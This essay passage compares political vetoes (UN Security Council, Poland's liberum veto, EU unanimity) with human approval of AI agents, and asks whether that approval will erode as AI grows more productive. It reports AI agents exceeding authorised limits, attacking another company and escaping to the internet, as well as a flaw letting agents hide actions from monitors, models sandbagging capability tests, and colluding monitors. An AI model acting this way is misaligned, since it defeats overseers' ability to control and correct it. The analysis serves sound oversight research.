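In an example with invented numbers, policies lie on a line from 0 to 100. The present policy is at 20, where the vetoing power wants it, and the superpower wants 90. The superpower can reach 80 alone, but acting without the Council's approval carries a penalty equivalent to 15 points. Its total loss is 10 + 15 = 25, so it prefers any resolution above 65 to acting alone. The vetoing power prefers any resolution below 80 to the superpower acting alone. Both therefore gain from a resolution between 65 and 80, which the vetoing power would block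 if the superpower could not act alone.

The superpower's threat to act alone has to be believable. If the penalty for acting alone were 65 points, the superpower would lose 75 in total, more than the 70 it loses by accepting the present situation, and the vetoing power could safely refuse. If the vetoing power wrongly thinks the superpower is bluffing, the superpower acts alone and both end up worse off.

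Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applies Voeten's argument to Syria's chemical weapons. Russia had vetoed three draft resolutions on Syria by July 2012. In September 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes, Russia agreed to a plan to remove the weapons, and the Council endorsed it unanimously. In May 2014, when there was no threat of strikes, Russia vetoed another draft on Syria. The timing supports the argument, though Russia may also have had its own reasons to want the weapons gone.

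The Strait of Hormuz is a harder case. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran blocked shipping through the strait. Bahrain's first draft resolution would have authorised military force. Ada Derana's *Russia and China veto UN Security Council vote on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that weeks of negotiation reduced it to encouraging defensive efforts. Russia and China still vetoed it, although it won 11 votes, according to Reuters' *China and Russia veto U.N. resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping* (2026). The United States was already acting outside the Council, so Russia and China could not prevent a war by conceding. The option of acting outside the Council seems to give a state more bargaining power before it acts than afterwards.

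Acting without the Council still has a political drawback. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, argues that governments and citizens want the Council's approval mainly as political reassurance about the consequences of using force. That gives even the strongest states a reason to keep the Council. But this explanation covers only states with enough military power or allies to act without it. Civilians in Gaza could not do so, and they also had no say in amending the UN Charter under Article 108.

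The three explanations are complementary. The five permanent members can each block a Charter amendment abolishing the veto, the fear of losing a great power discourages other states from replacing the UN with a new organization, and the most influential states can tolerate the veto because they can act outside the Council. The first explanation is the best supported, since the five have ratified amendments that left their vetoes intact but none that removed them.

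### Ways around the veto

The oldest workaround is the General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950. If a veto stops the Council from acting, nine of its members can refer the matter to the Assembly, and that referral cannot be vetoed. A majority of the Assembly's members can also take up the matter without a referral. The Assembly can then recommend action by a two-thirds vote, but its recommendations, unlike the Council's decisions, are not binding.

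The Council has made eight such referrals, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022. In that session the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, set one up in 2023. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire in Gaza in December 2024, but the United States vetoed two more ceasefire drafts in the Security Council in 2025. Assembly votes have been most useful when states were willing to act and needed only a recommendation.

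Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports one such debate on 1 October 2026. Another, on Western Sahara, was due on 10 November. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* notes that the Assembly can't overturn the veto. The vetoing state does not have to speak at the debate, though up to March 2026 every one had chosen to.

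The rule resembles a very mild talking filibuster, since a state that blocks a draft has to give only one speech. Security Council Report concludes that the rule "has not curtailed the use of the veto". Vetoes defeated seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Relations between the great powers were getting worse, so more drafts might have been vetoed without the rule, but its effect was clearly not large.

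Voluntary codes have done little more. By March 2026, 130 states had promised not to vote against credible draft resolutions to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and Mexico had gathered 107 supporters for a similar pledge that would apply only to the permanent members. Of those members, only France and Britain have joined the first code, and only France supports the second. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, so the codes mostly restrain states that had already stopped using it.

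Coalitions acting without the Council have changed more. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without Council approval because its members expected a Russian veto. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, and within months 11 countries had set up their own monitoring team. But a coalition answers only to its members, and any powerful state can claim the same right to act without the Council for a worse cause.

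The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken its promises, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025. Russia and China deny that it was valid, and in September 2026 they weakened enforcement by vetoing the panel of experts that would have monitored the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) quotes Britain's view that the sanctions still bind every state, but also reports that the committee overseeing them has no chair and cannot work.

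Formal reform has made little progress. The General Assembly has held talks on it since 2009, and world leaders promised in September 2024 to "intensify" their efforts on the veto. A year later, some permanent members kept an explicit mention of the veto out of a passage on stopping atrocities. In March 2026, Security Council Report considered a Charter amendment unlikely in the near to medium term. Slovenia's president has suggested asking the International Court of Justice whether a permanent member may lawfully use its veto in cases of genocide. The Assembly could request this opinion by itself, but it would not be binding.

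### Poland and the European Union

Poland's liberum veto let any deputy end a session of the Sejm, the country's parliament, and cancel everything passed in it. A deputy first ended a session alone in 1652. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III in the eighteenth century, only one session passed any laws. Foreign powers needed to bribe only one deputy to end a session. This is an extreme case of Hamilton's argument about corruption, and he compared the American Congress to a "Polish diet" for the same reason.

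Any deputy could also have vetoed a bill to abolish the veto. But Polish custom allowed a Sejm to meet as a "confederation", an emergency form that decided by majority. Reformers used one to pass the constitution of 3 May 1791, which ended the liberum veto. Russia had guaranteed the old system by treaty because it kept Poland weak. Russia invaded in 1792, and by 1795 it had divided the whole country with Prussia and Austria. The veto had lasted so long partly because it benefited these powerful neighbours.

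The European Union has found a more peaceful way to switch procedures. Its sanctions require the agreement of all 27 governments. They had to renew the freeze on Russian state assets every six months, so Hungary alone could have released the money. On 12 December 2025 the governments instead used emergency economic powers, which need only a qualified majority, to freeze about €210 billion indefinitely. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the move. The treaties still require unanimity for most foreign policy, and changing them takes the consent of every member.

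A week later the leaders considered lending Ukraine money backed by the frozen assets. Belgium, which held most of the assets, feared that Russia would sue it. The others might have outvoted Belgium, but they would have needed its cooperation afterwards. The leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the financial markets, and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from sharing the cost.

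## Is human approval of AI work already being dropped because it is slow?

A programmer can give up a human veto over an AI system by changing a setting, whereas ending the filibuster takes a majority of the Senate. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, often work faster than a person can check them, so every request for permission takes up someone's time.

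In 2025 and 2026, some people responded by removing the approval step. Others kept it but approved almost everything without looking closely, or kept it only for the riskiest cases. The logs do not always distinguish these outcomes, because an approval looks the same whether or not anyone read the work.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Under its original default settings, it waited for the user to approve or refuse before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could give up some or all of this veto by telling the program not to ask again about a type of command, writing rules that allowed many commands at once, or bypassing the prompts altogether.

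Each approval prompt takes only a moment, but the user has to be there to answer it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that with prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of these prompts. It later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

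A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if only three in 100 deserved refusal. When Claude presented a plan for a task, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may have been saving their attention for the decisions that mattered most, though a user can also reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

More experienced users also gave up approval more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The data covered only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning.

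Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that these users had switched to watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. But users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or corrections, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

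### An AI system approves instead

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. In Claude Code, auto mode works as follows:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do edits inside the user's project.
2. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks other actions, such as commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot talk it into approving.
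3. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

Auto mode therefore narrows human approval to a small number of cases, and an AI model largely decides which ones.

Anthropic tested the change on 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what the study was measuring. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

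This is good evidence that people can keep approving commands long after they stop checking them. Programmers probably do this less often at work than the testers did, because the testers had no files of their own to lose.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

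The classifier also missed 17% of the 52 real cases in an earlier test where Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been checking every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run for longer. Anthropic decided what to measure and publish, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records. It used its own models to judge how harmful many of the actions were. The data leave out any harm that its safety systems did not detect and any review that customers did later in their own systems. The figures are most reliable on what users clicked, and much less so on whether giving up approval made anyone safer.

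Unlike a Senate majority, a programmer who turns off the prompts is giving up her own veto. Nobody has a reason to retaliate, so R in the rule B > L + R is close to zero. She has some reason to be careful because she bears part of the loss if the agent deletes her work, but she may bear little of the loss if it leaks her customers' data.

### Three times the code, half as many more reviewers

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a software company with several hundred engineers. The company gave the researchers its internal records but took no part in the analysis, so this evidence is more independent than Anthropic's.

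In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Of the 802 developers in the researchers' data, 564 were active for at least three months. Their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI tools may not explain the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

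Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
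| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Humans were reviewing more code than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later about 310. Humans reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the later 310, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

So the company dropped human approval for many changes, and the approval that remained seems to have become less thorough. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. A reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, but if reviewers had been reading everything as closely as before, they would probably have commented on more.

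The study also gives a good idea of how long careful review took. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes that received written human comments took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of the process. That figure rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all changes recovered because the company sent more of them around this queue. Late in the study, it did so partly through automatic approval.

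The study found that changes labelled as written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review, after allowing for author, month and size. It does not establish that the company reserved human review for the riskiest changes, which would count as narrowing approval.

The loss of review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not disproportionately likely to be followed by a fix. But these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet, and code that will be hard to maintain in a few years. The results also come from one company that was unusually keen on AI, so the same shift may be slower elsewhere.

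A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), suggests that it is not unique. Interviews indicated that people turned to AI review because they had too many pull requests, though it did not solve the problem. Between 39% and 46% used AI to write review comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it write them unchecked. People therefore remained involved more often than not, and an AI system that comments by itself may not have the power to approve.

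### Pledges and pauses

AI companies can also veto their own work by stopping a model's training or deciding not to release it. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for developing more capable models, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the argument that competition erodes human influence over AI.

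But companies did pause later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

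OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In late September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

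These decisions are the best evidence that people will still use a human veto when it holds up work. They also show that a written pledge is a poor guide to what a company will do, since Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping its promise. However, the promise was about stopping development, and the pauses stopped only part of it for a few weeks.

The companies also had strong reasons of their own to stop. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so carrying on could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. A company that pauses after a visible failure might still drop a slow approval step that has never caught anything.

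Outsiders can hardly judge whether the pauses were long enough. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Companies' announcements also leave out times when staff wanted to pause and managers refused.

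OpenAI's new monitoring narrows human approval more cautiously than auto mode does. Automated systems check the agents' actions and pass likely violations of critical security limits to staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A reviewer who runs out of time therefore stops the agent, much as an absent senator helps to defeat cloture. Help Net Security reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

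### When the law requires a human

If the law requires human approval, a company cannot lawfully drop it just because it is slow. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much.

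For most uses, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for policing and border control.

The duty was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but a law that came into force six days earlier postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. This is only weak evidence that lawmakers found human oversight too slow, because they also postponed the other high-risk duties, and the technical standards companies needed were late. But for at least 16 more months, companies can design these systems without meeting Article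 14.

In 2026, California passed a narrower law on firing and disciplining workers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling it overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The new law takes effect on 1 July 2027, and its text is in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the result, and they cannot use the result if that person finds it inaccurate or cannot confirm it. Employers can waive the rule only through a collective agreement with a union.

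The bill originally required independent verification whenever a system assisted in such a decision, according to *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The final law lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. A manager could therefore glance at the figures behind a low score, agree with them and record that a human had checked, and the worker could lose her job for a reason nobody had really examined.

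The penalty may not do much to prevent this. Suppose a proper review takes four hours of a manager's time and costs $200, and an employer who skips it has a one in ten chance of being caught. With a civil penalty of $500 per violation, the expected penalty is only $50. Courts can also award damages and legal fees, which could make skipping the review much more expensive. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer also has to prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

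## Would a human veto over highly productive AI systems last?

A permission prompt takes up a few seconds of a programmer's time. A human veto over an AI system that designs medicines or runs factories could cost people far more, because refusing would mean going without what the system produces. The argument that such a veto will not last runs as follows:

1. When people refuse or delay what an AI system proposes, they forgo what it would have produced.
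2. The more productive the system becomes, the more they forgo.
3. Somebody who bears this loss can remove the veto or get around it.
4. That person will do so once the loss exceeds the harm they expect from removing it.
5. So if AI systems keep becoming more productive, people will eventually remove the veto.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that the expected harm from removing the veto grows more slowly than the gains. A more productive system may also be more dangerous, in which case the gains might never exceed the harm.

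The argument adapts a broader one from *Position*, in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. They call this "gradual disempowerment". Kulveit gives the main reason in a follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Economies and states have served people largely because they depended on them, and will probably serve them less well once human thinking stops being useful. A government that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to listen when its citizens refuse something than one that depends on their work.

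Two later papers apply this to human approval. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) treats an organisation's costs as the sum of human review, AI work and delay. Competition pushes the organisation to cut review, first on routine tasks and then on less routine ones, in steps that each seem reasonable. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people may keep their votes and formal authority but lose real power. A veto could therefore remain formally in place after its holders no longer know enough to use it.

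Nobody seems to have published a comparison between this argument and the history of the filibuster, so the comparison is an inference.

### When the gains double every year

In the rule B > L + R, B is now the value of what the veto blocks to whoever can remove the veto. L is the harm they expect to suffer without it, and R is retaliation, such as fines or lost customers. As an invented example, suppose B starts at 1 and doubles every year, while L + R starts at 20.

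| Year | B | L + R if it stays the same | L + R if it grows 50% a year | L + R if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 101 | 320 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 152 | 640 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,153 | 20,480 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 20 | 1,730 | 40,960 |

If L + R stays at 20, the veto lasts about 4.3 years. If L + R grows by 50% a year, the veto lasts about 10.4 years. If the danger grows as fast as the gains and L + R also doubles every year, the veto lasts indefinitely.

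A large fixed penalty for removing the veto does surprisingly little to delay its removal. Raising L + R from 20 to 40 delays removal by one year, and raising it a thousandfold delays removal by only ten years. The growth rates matter much more than the starting values.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar result with a model of bargaining between humans and AI. If the AI does not care about people, they stay as well off as before only while it needs what they supply or they can inflict a large enough loss on it. Once the AI no longer needs them, that loss, as a share of what the AI can produce, must exceed the share of resources people need to stay that well off.

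Suppose people need a tenth of all resources and can impose a loss of 30 on an AI that could produce 100. They are safe, because the AI would lose more by fighting them than by giving them the 10 they need. If output grows to 400 and the loss they can impose stays at 30, they are no longer safe, because a tenth of output is now 40. Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less and that their power to impose losses will not keep up with output. The model works out what follows from these assumptions but doesn't test them.

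B also might not double. Extra output matters less to people who already have plenty, so B could grow more slowly than production. This is less likely for a company whose rivals are also growing, because it has to keep up with them.

The person deciding also relies on an estimate of the danger, and that estimate may fall while the danger stays the same. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. A company could therefore go a decade without an accident and conclude that its reviewers were unnecessary, even though it had learned very little about the risk. Meanwhile, the gains from dropping review would appear in its accounts every quarter.

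### Would everyone lose the veto?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the Kulveit paper, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and computers and receive the income. Only a few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies. These leaders deal with each other repeatedly, so they could punish anyone who broke an agreement, and if AI systems were aligned (reliably acting as people intend), the systems could give them honest warnings. The notes question whether these leaders would compete so hard that they lost control themselves. They offer a rough guess that scenarios where everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

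David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, disagrees. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in August 2025, he argued that humans could lose control even if AI systems followed their operators' goals, because wider social forces would still push in that direction. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. Both his figure and the critic's ratio are judgments, and he and the critic disagree mainly about how well a few powerful people could cooperate.

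The critic has the better argument about those at the top, but a veto that only they hold is little help to anyone else. If an automated system refuses someone a loan, the bank owner's power to switch the system off doesn't help her. In one of Mohseni's calculated examples, a small group controls something the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, that group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else needs the AI to be well aligned long before that.

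The critical notes also question whether keeping the veto would be good. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might decide better, so insisting on human approval could be like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without controlling AI systems directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

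This is a good reason not to treat every abandoned approval step as a loss of control. A hospital might let an AI system schedule operations without asking anyone, as long as its managers could change the priorities or replace the system. But this power is also a human veto, and it faces the same pressure. If replacing the system would close the hospital for a month, the managers would be reluctant to do it even when they should.

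Another objection is that people will resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out social conflict and organised resistance, which could slow or reverse the trend. California's law on automated firing and the AI companies' pauses in 2026 give this some support, because in both cases people restricted AI after seeing or expecting harm. Resistance is most likely when the harm is visible and the victims can organise, so it may do less to prevent a slow loss of skill among reviewers.

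The critical notes make the related point that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. How much time depends on whether people can still restore the veto when they notice they need it.

### Where the Senate comparison breaks down

Senators expect to need the filibuster again when they lose their majority, and this accounts for much of L in the Senate. That protection is mostly missing when a company considers no longer reviewing its AI agents, because the company does not expect to change places with them. It would still risk accidents, lawsuits or misuse, but it may think these unlikely.

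Removing a human veto may also be harder to reverse than removing a legislative one. The House could bring back the disappearing quorum by changing its rules, but a company that drops human review may dismiss its reviewers and redesign its other software around the AI system's output. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* argues that such changes make the decision harder to undo the longer it lasts, even if everyone called it temporary. If a sufficiently capable system resisted correction, restoring the veto might be impossible.

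The risk that a veto can't be restored should make people more careful about removing it. Suppose removing it by mistake does 5 units of harm a year. The total harm is 5 units if the company can restore the veto after a year, but 100 units over 20 years if it can't. A manager who expects to leave in two years may count only the first 10 units, so a permanent mistake can look only twice as bad to her as a temporary one, rather than 20 times as bad.

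The people who profit from removing the veto may not bear the risks either. In the last column of the table, the veto never falls because L + R is always 20 times B. Suppose there is no retaliation and the 20 is the danger to society as a whole, of which the company bears only 3%. The company's own L is then 0.6, less than its B of 1, so it removes the veto at once. This remains true however often the danger doubles, because the company's share of it always stays below its gain. The veto in this example lasts forever only if whoever can remove it bears at least a twentieth of the harm.

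Many of the harms from senators' decisions also fall on other people. But no senator can make federal law without the Senate, whereas a company or a state can build AI systems whatever its rivals decide. Suppose two companies each have a human veto. A company would gain 8 units by removing its veto, but each removal would harm both companies by 6 units.

| Vetoes removed | Result for a company that removes its veto | Result for a company that keeps its veto |
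|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | 8 − 6 = 2 | −6 |
| Both | 8 − 12 = −4 | – |

Each company does better by removing its veto, whatever the other does. But if both remove their vetoes, each ends up with −4, when both could have had 0 by keeping them. The 51st senator decides whether the filibuster survives, but a human veto over AI may depend on the company most eager to drop it, if that company's systems can endanger everyone and its success pressures the others to follow.

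The comparison also depends on who holds the veto:

| Holder | Who could remove the veto | What might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The user, or the company that chooses the default setting | Other people may bear the harm |
| A company | Its managers | Rivals gain while it waits |
| A legislature | A later majority | Companies can work in other countries |
| A treaty body | The member states, under the treaty's terms | A state can leave or disobey |

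A legislature is closest to the Senate case, since its members face elections and can bind every company in the country at once. In 2026, Persuasion's *We need an AI regulator* reported that American opinion had shifted towards having the government approve new AI models in advance, because national security officials feared for the government's data. Advance approval would give the state a veto that a company could not remove by itself. But the state would also share in the gains from approving a model, through tax revenue and military strength, so its B could grow too.

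### Making the veto hard to repeal

A treaty on AI could require every member's consent to weaken its human veto, just as the UN Charter protects the permanent members' vetoes. The veto would then survive even if B grew far larger than L + R for most members.

A human veto that did more harm than good would be hard to correct. Suppose reviewers hold up each of 20 AI-designed medicines for two years, and each medicine would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. The delay leads to 40,000 deaths. If the reviewers also block one dangerous medicine that would have killed 10,000 people, the veto has still led to 30,000 more deaths than it prevented. The reviewers may still think the veto was worthwhile, because people would blame them for approving the dangerous medicine, while the patients who died waiting would be much harder to identify. Hamilton similarly complained that people overlook the good that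 minority vetoes prevent.

Such a veto would also tempt people to go around it, as states have done at the UN. Mohseni argues that a device to bind future AI systems is most likely to work if people build it while they can still stop the transition to more capable, independent AI. Once the AI is stronger, it has more power over the terms and may be able to outwit whoever enforces them. But people have the least reason to accept a strict veto early on, when the danger still seems remote.

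### Covering fewer decisions

A veto that applied only to decisions with severe or irreversible consequences would block much less. If this cut B to a tenth of its value in the first example, the veto would last about 7.6 years instead of 4.3. Buchanan and Tullock's argument for matching the voting threshold to the possible harm also supports a narrow veto.

But this gains only about three years if B keeps doubling, and the veto's scope could shrink further, as the filibuster's did for nominations between 2013 and 2017. Somebody also has to decide which cases are dangerous. An AI system might divide a dangerous project into 50 steps that each seem harmless, and none would reach a human.

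Limiting the veto to highly capable systems could also cause tests to miss them. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system may do better by hiding its ability in tests, even if it is aligned. In the model, this holds when highly capable systems are not too common and the loss from hiding is small compared with the expected value of continuing. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

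### Reviewing faster

If the reviewers in the medicine example took a day instead of two years, about 55 people would die because of the delay instead of 40,000. People would have much less reason to remove the veto, and the reviewers could still reject the dangerous medicine. But faster review wouldn't reduce the loss from rejecting valuable work, so B would still grow if the reviewers did that often.

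The main weakness is that people may be unable to judge a complicated proposal in a day. They would then have to rely on AI systems for most of the checking, and those systems might have the same faults as the ones they check. Mohseni models this with AI variants that spread faster when they keep more resources for themselves. Suppose aligned variants leave a fifth of their resources to people, misaligned variants leave nothing, and monitors take everything from each misaligned variant they catch. If outside monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, those variants keep half their resources on average, while aligned variants keep four-fifths, so the misaligned variants die out.

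If the monitors come from the same population as the systems they monitor, the misaligned monitors catch none of the misaligned variants. Once misaligned variants exceed 60% of the population, fewer than a fifth of them are caught, and they take over. If the monitors caught only a quarter to begin with, the misaligned variants would take over once they exceeded 20% of the population. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

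### Making refusals scarce

A reviewer who could refuse only ten proposals a year would save her refusals for the proposals that worried her most, much as a limit on filibusters would make a party choose which bills to block. Careless refusals would become rarer, so the veto would provoke less resentment.

A fixed number of refusals would protect people less as AI systems did more. Ten refusals cover 1% of 1,000 proposals but only 0.01% of 100,000. The reviewer might also use up her refusals by June and have to accept something worse in November. She could instead pay a fee for each refusal. But if the fee rose with the value of the blocked work, it would soon be too high for anyone to pay, and if it were fixed, it would eventually be too small to discourage refusals.

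Making refusals burdensome is also riskier here than in the Senate. A party usually knows which bills it dislikes, but a reviewer may refuse because she doesn't understand a proposal, and the burden would discourage her most in those cases. It might do less damage if it applied only to refusals without a stated reason.

### Agreeing with competitors

In the two-company example, an agreement to keep both vetoes would leave each company with 0 instead of −4. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because AI systems are faster and potentially cheaper. It suggests a related approach, in which each nation insists that its adversaries keep human control over their weapons. This is easier for a government than unilateral restraint, because a country can want its rival to be careful even if it would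 rather not be careful itself.

An agreement directly addresses the problem of rivals acting alone, which the other designs leave largely unsolved. It might also be feasible while only a few companies and states can build the most capable systems. But the companies could use it to hold back products that customers need, and the people who benefit from those products would have no say in the agreement.

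Inspectors would also struggle to verify it. They can count missiles, but the records would not show whether an officer had studied a target before approving it. Control over AI chips would give them something to withhold from a country that cheated. Mohseni warns that whoever controls the chips may use this leverage for their own benefit.

The temptation to cheat would grow too. Suppose a member secretly drops its veto and the others take two years to find out. If the gain from doing so starts at 1 and doubles every year, cheating in the first two years brings in 1 + 2 = 3. Two years of cheating that start five years later bring in 32 + 64 = 96. A penalty of 10 would deter the earlier violation but not the later one, so the members would have to keep raising the penalty or learn to catch cheating much sooner.
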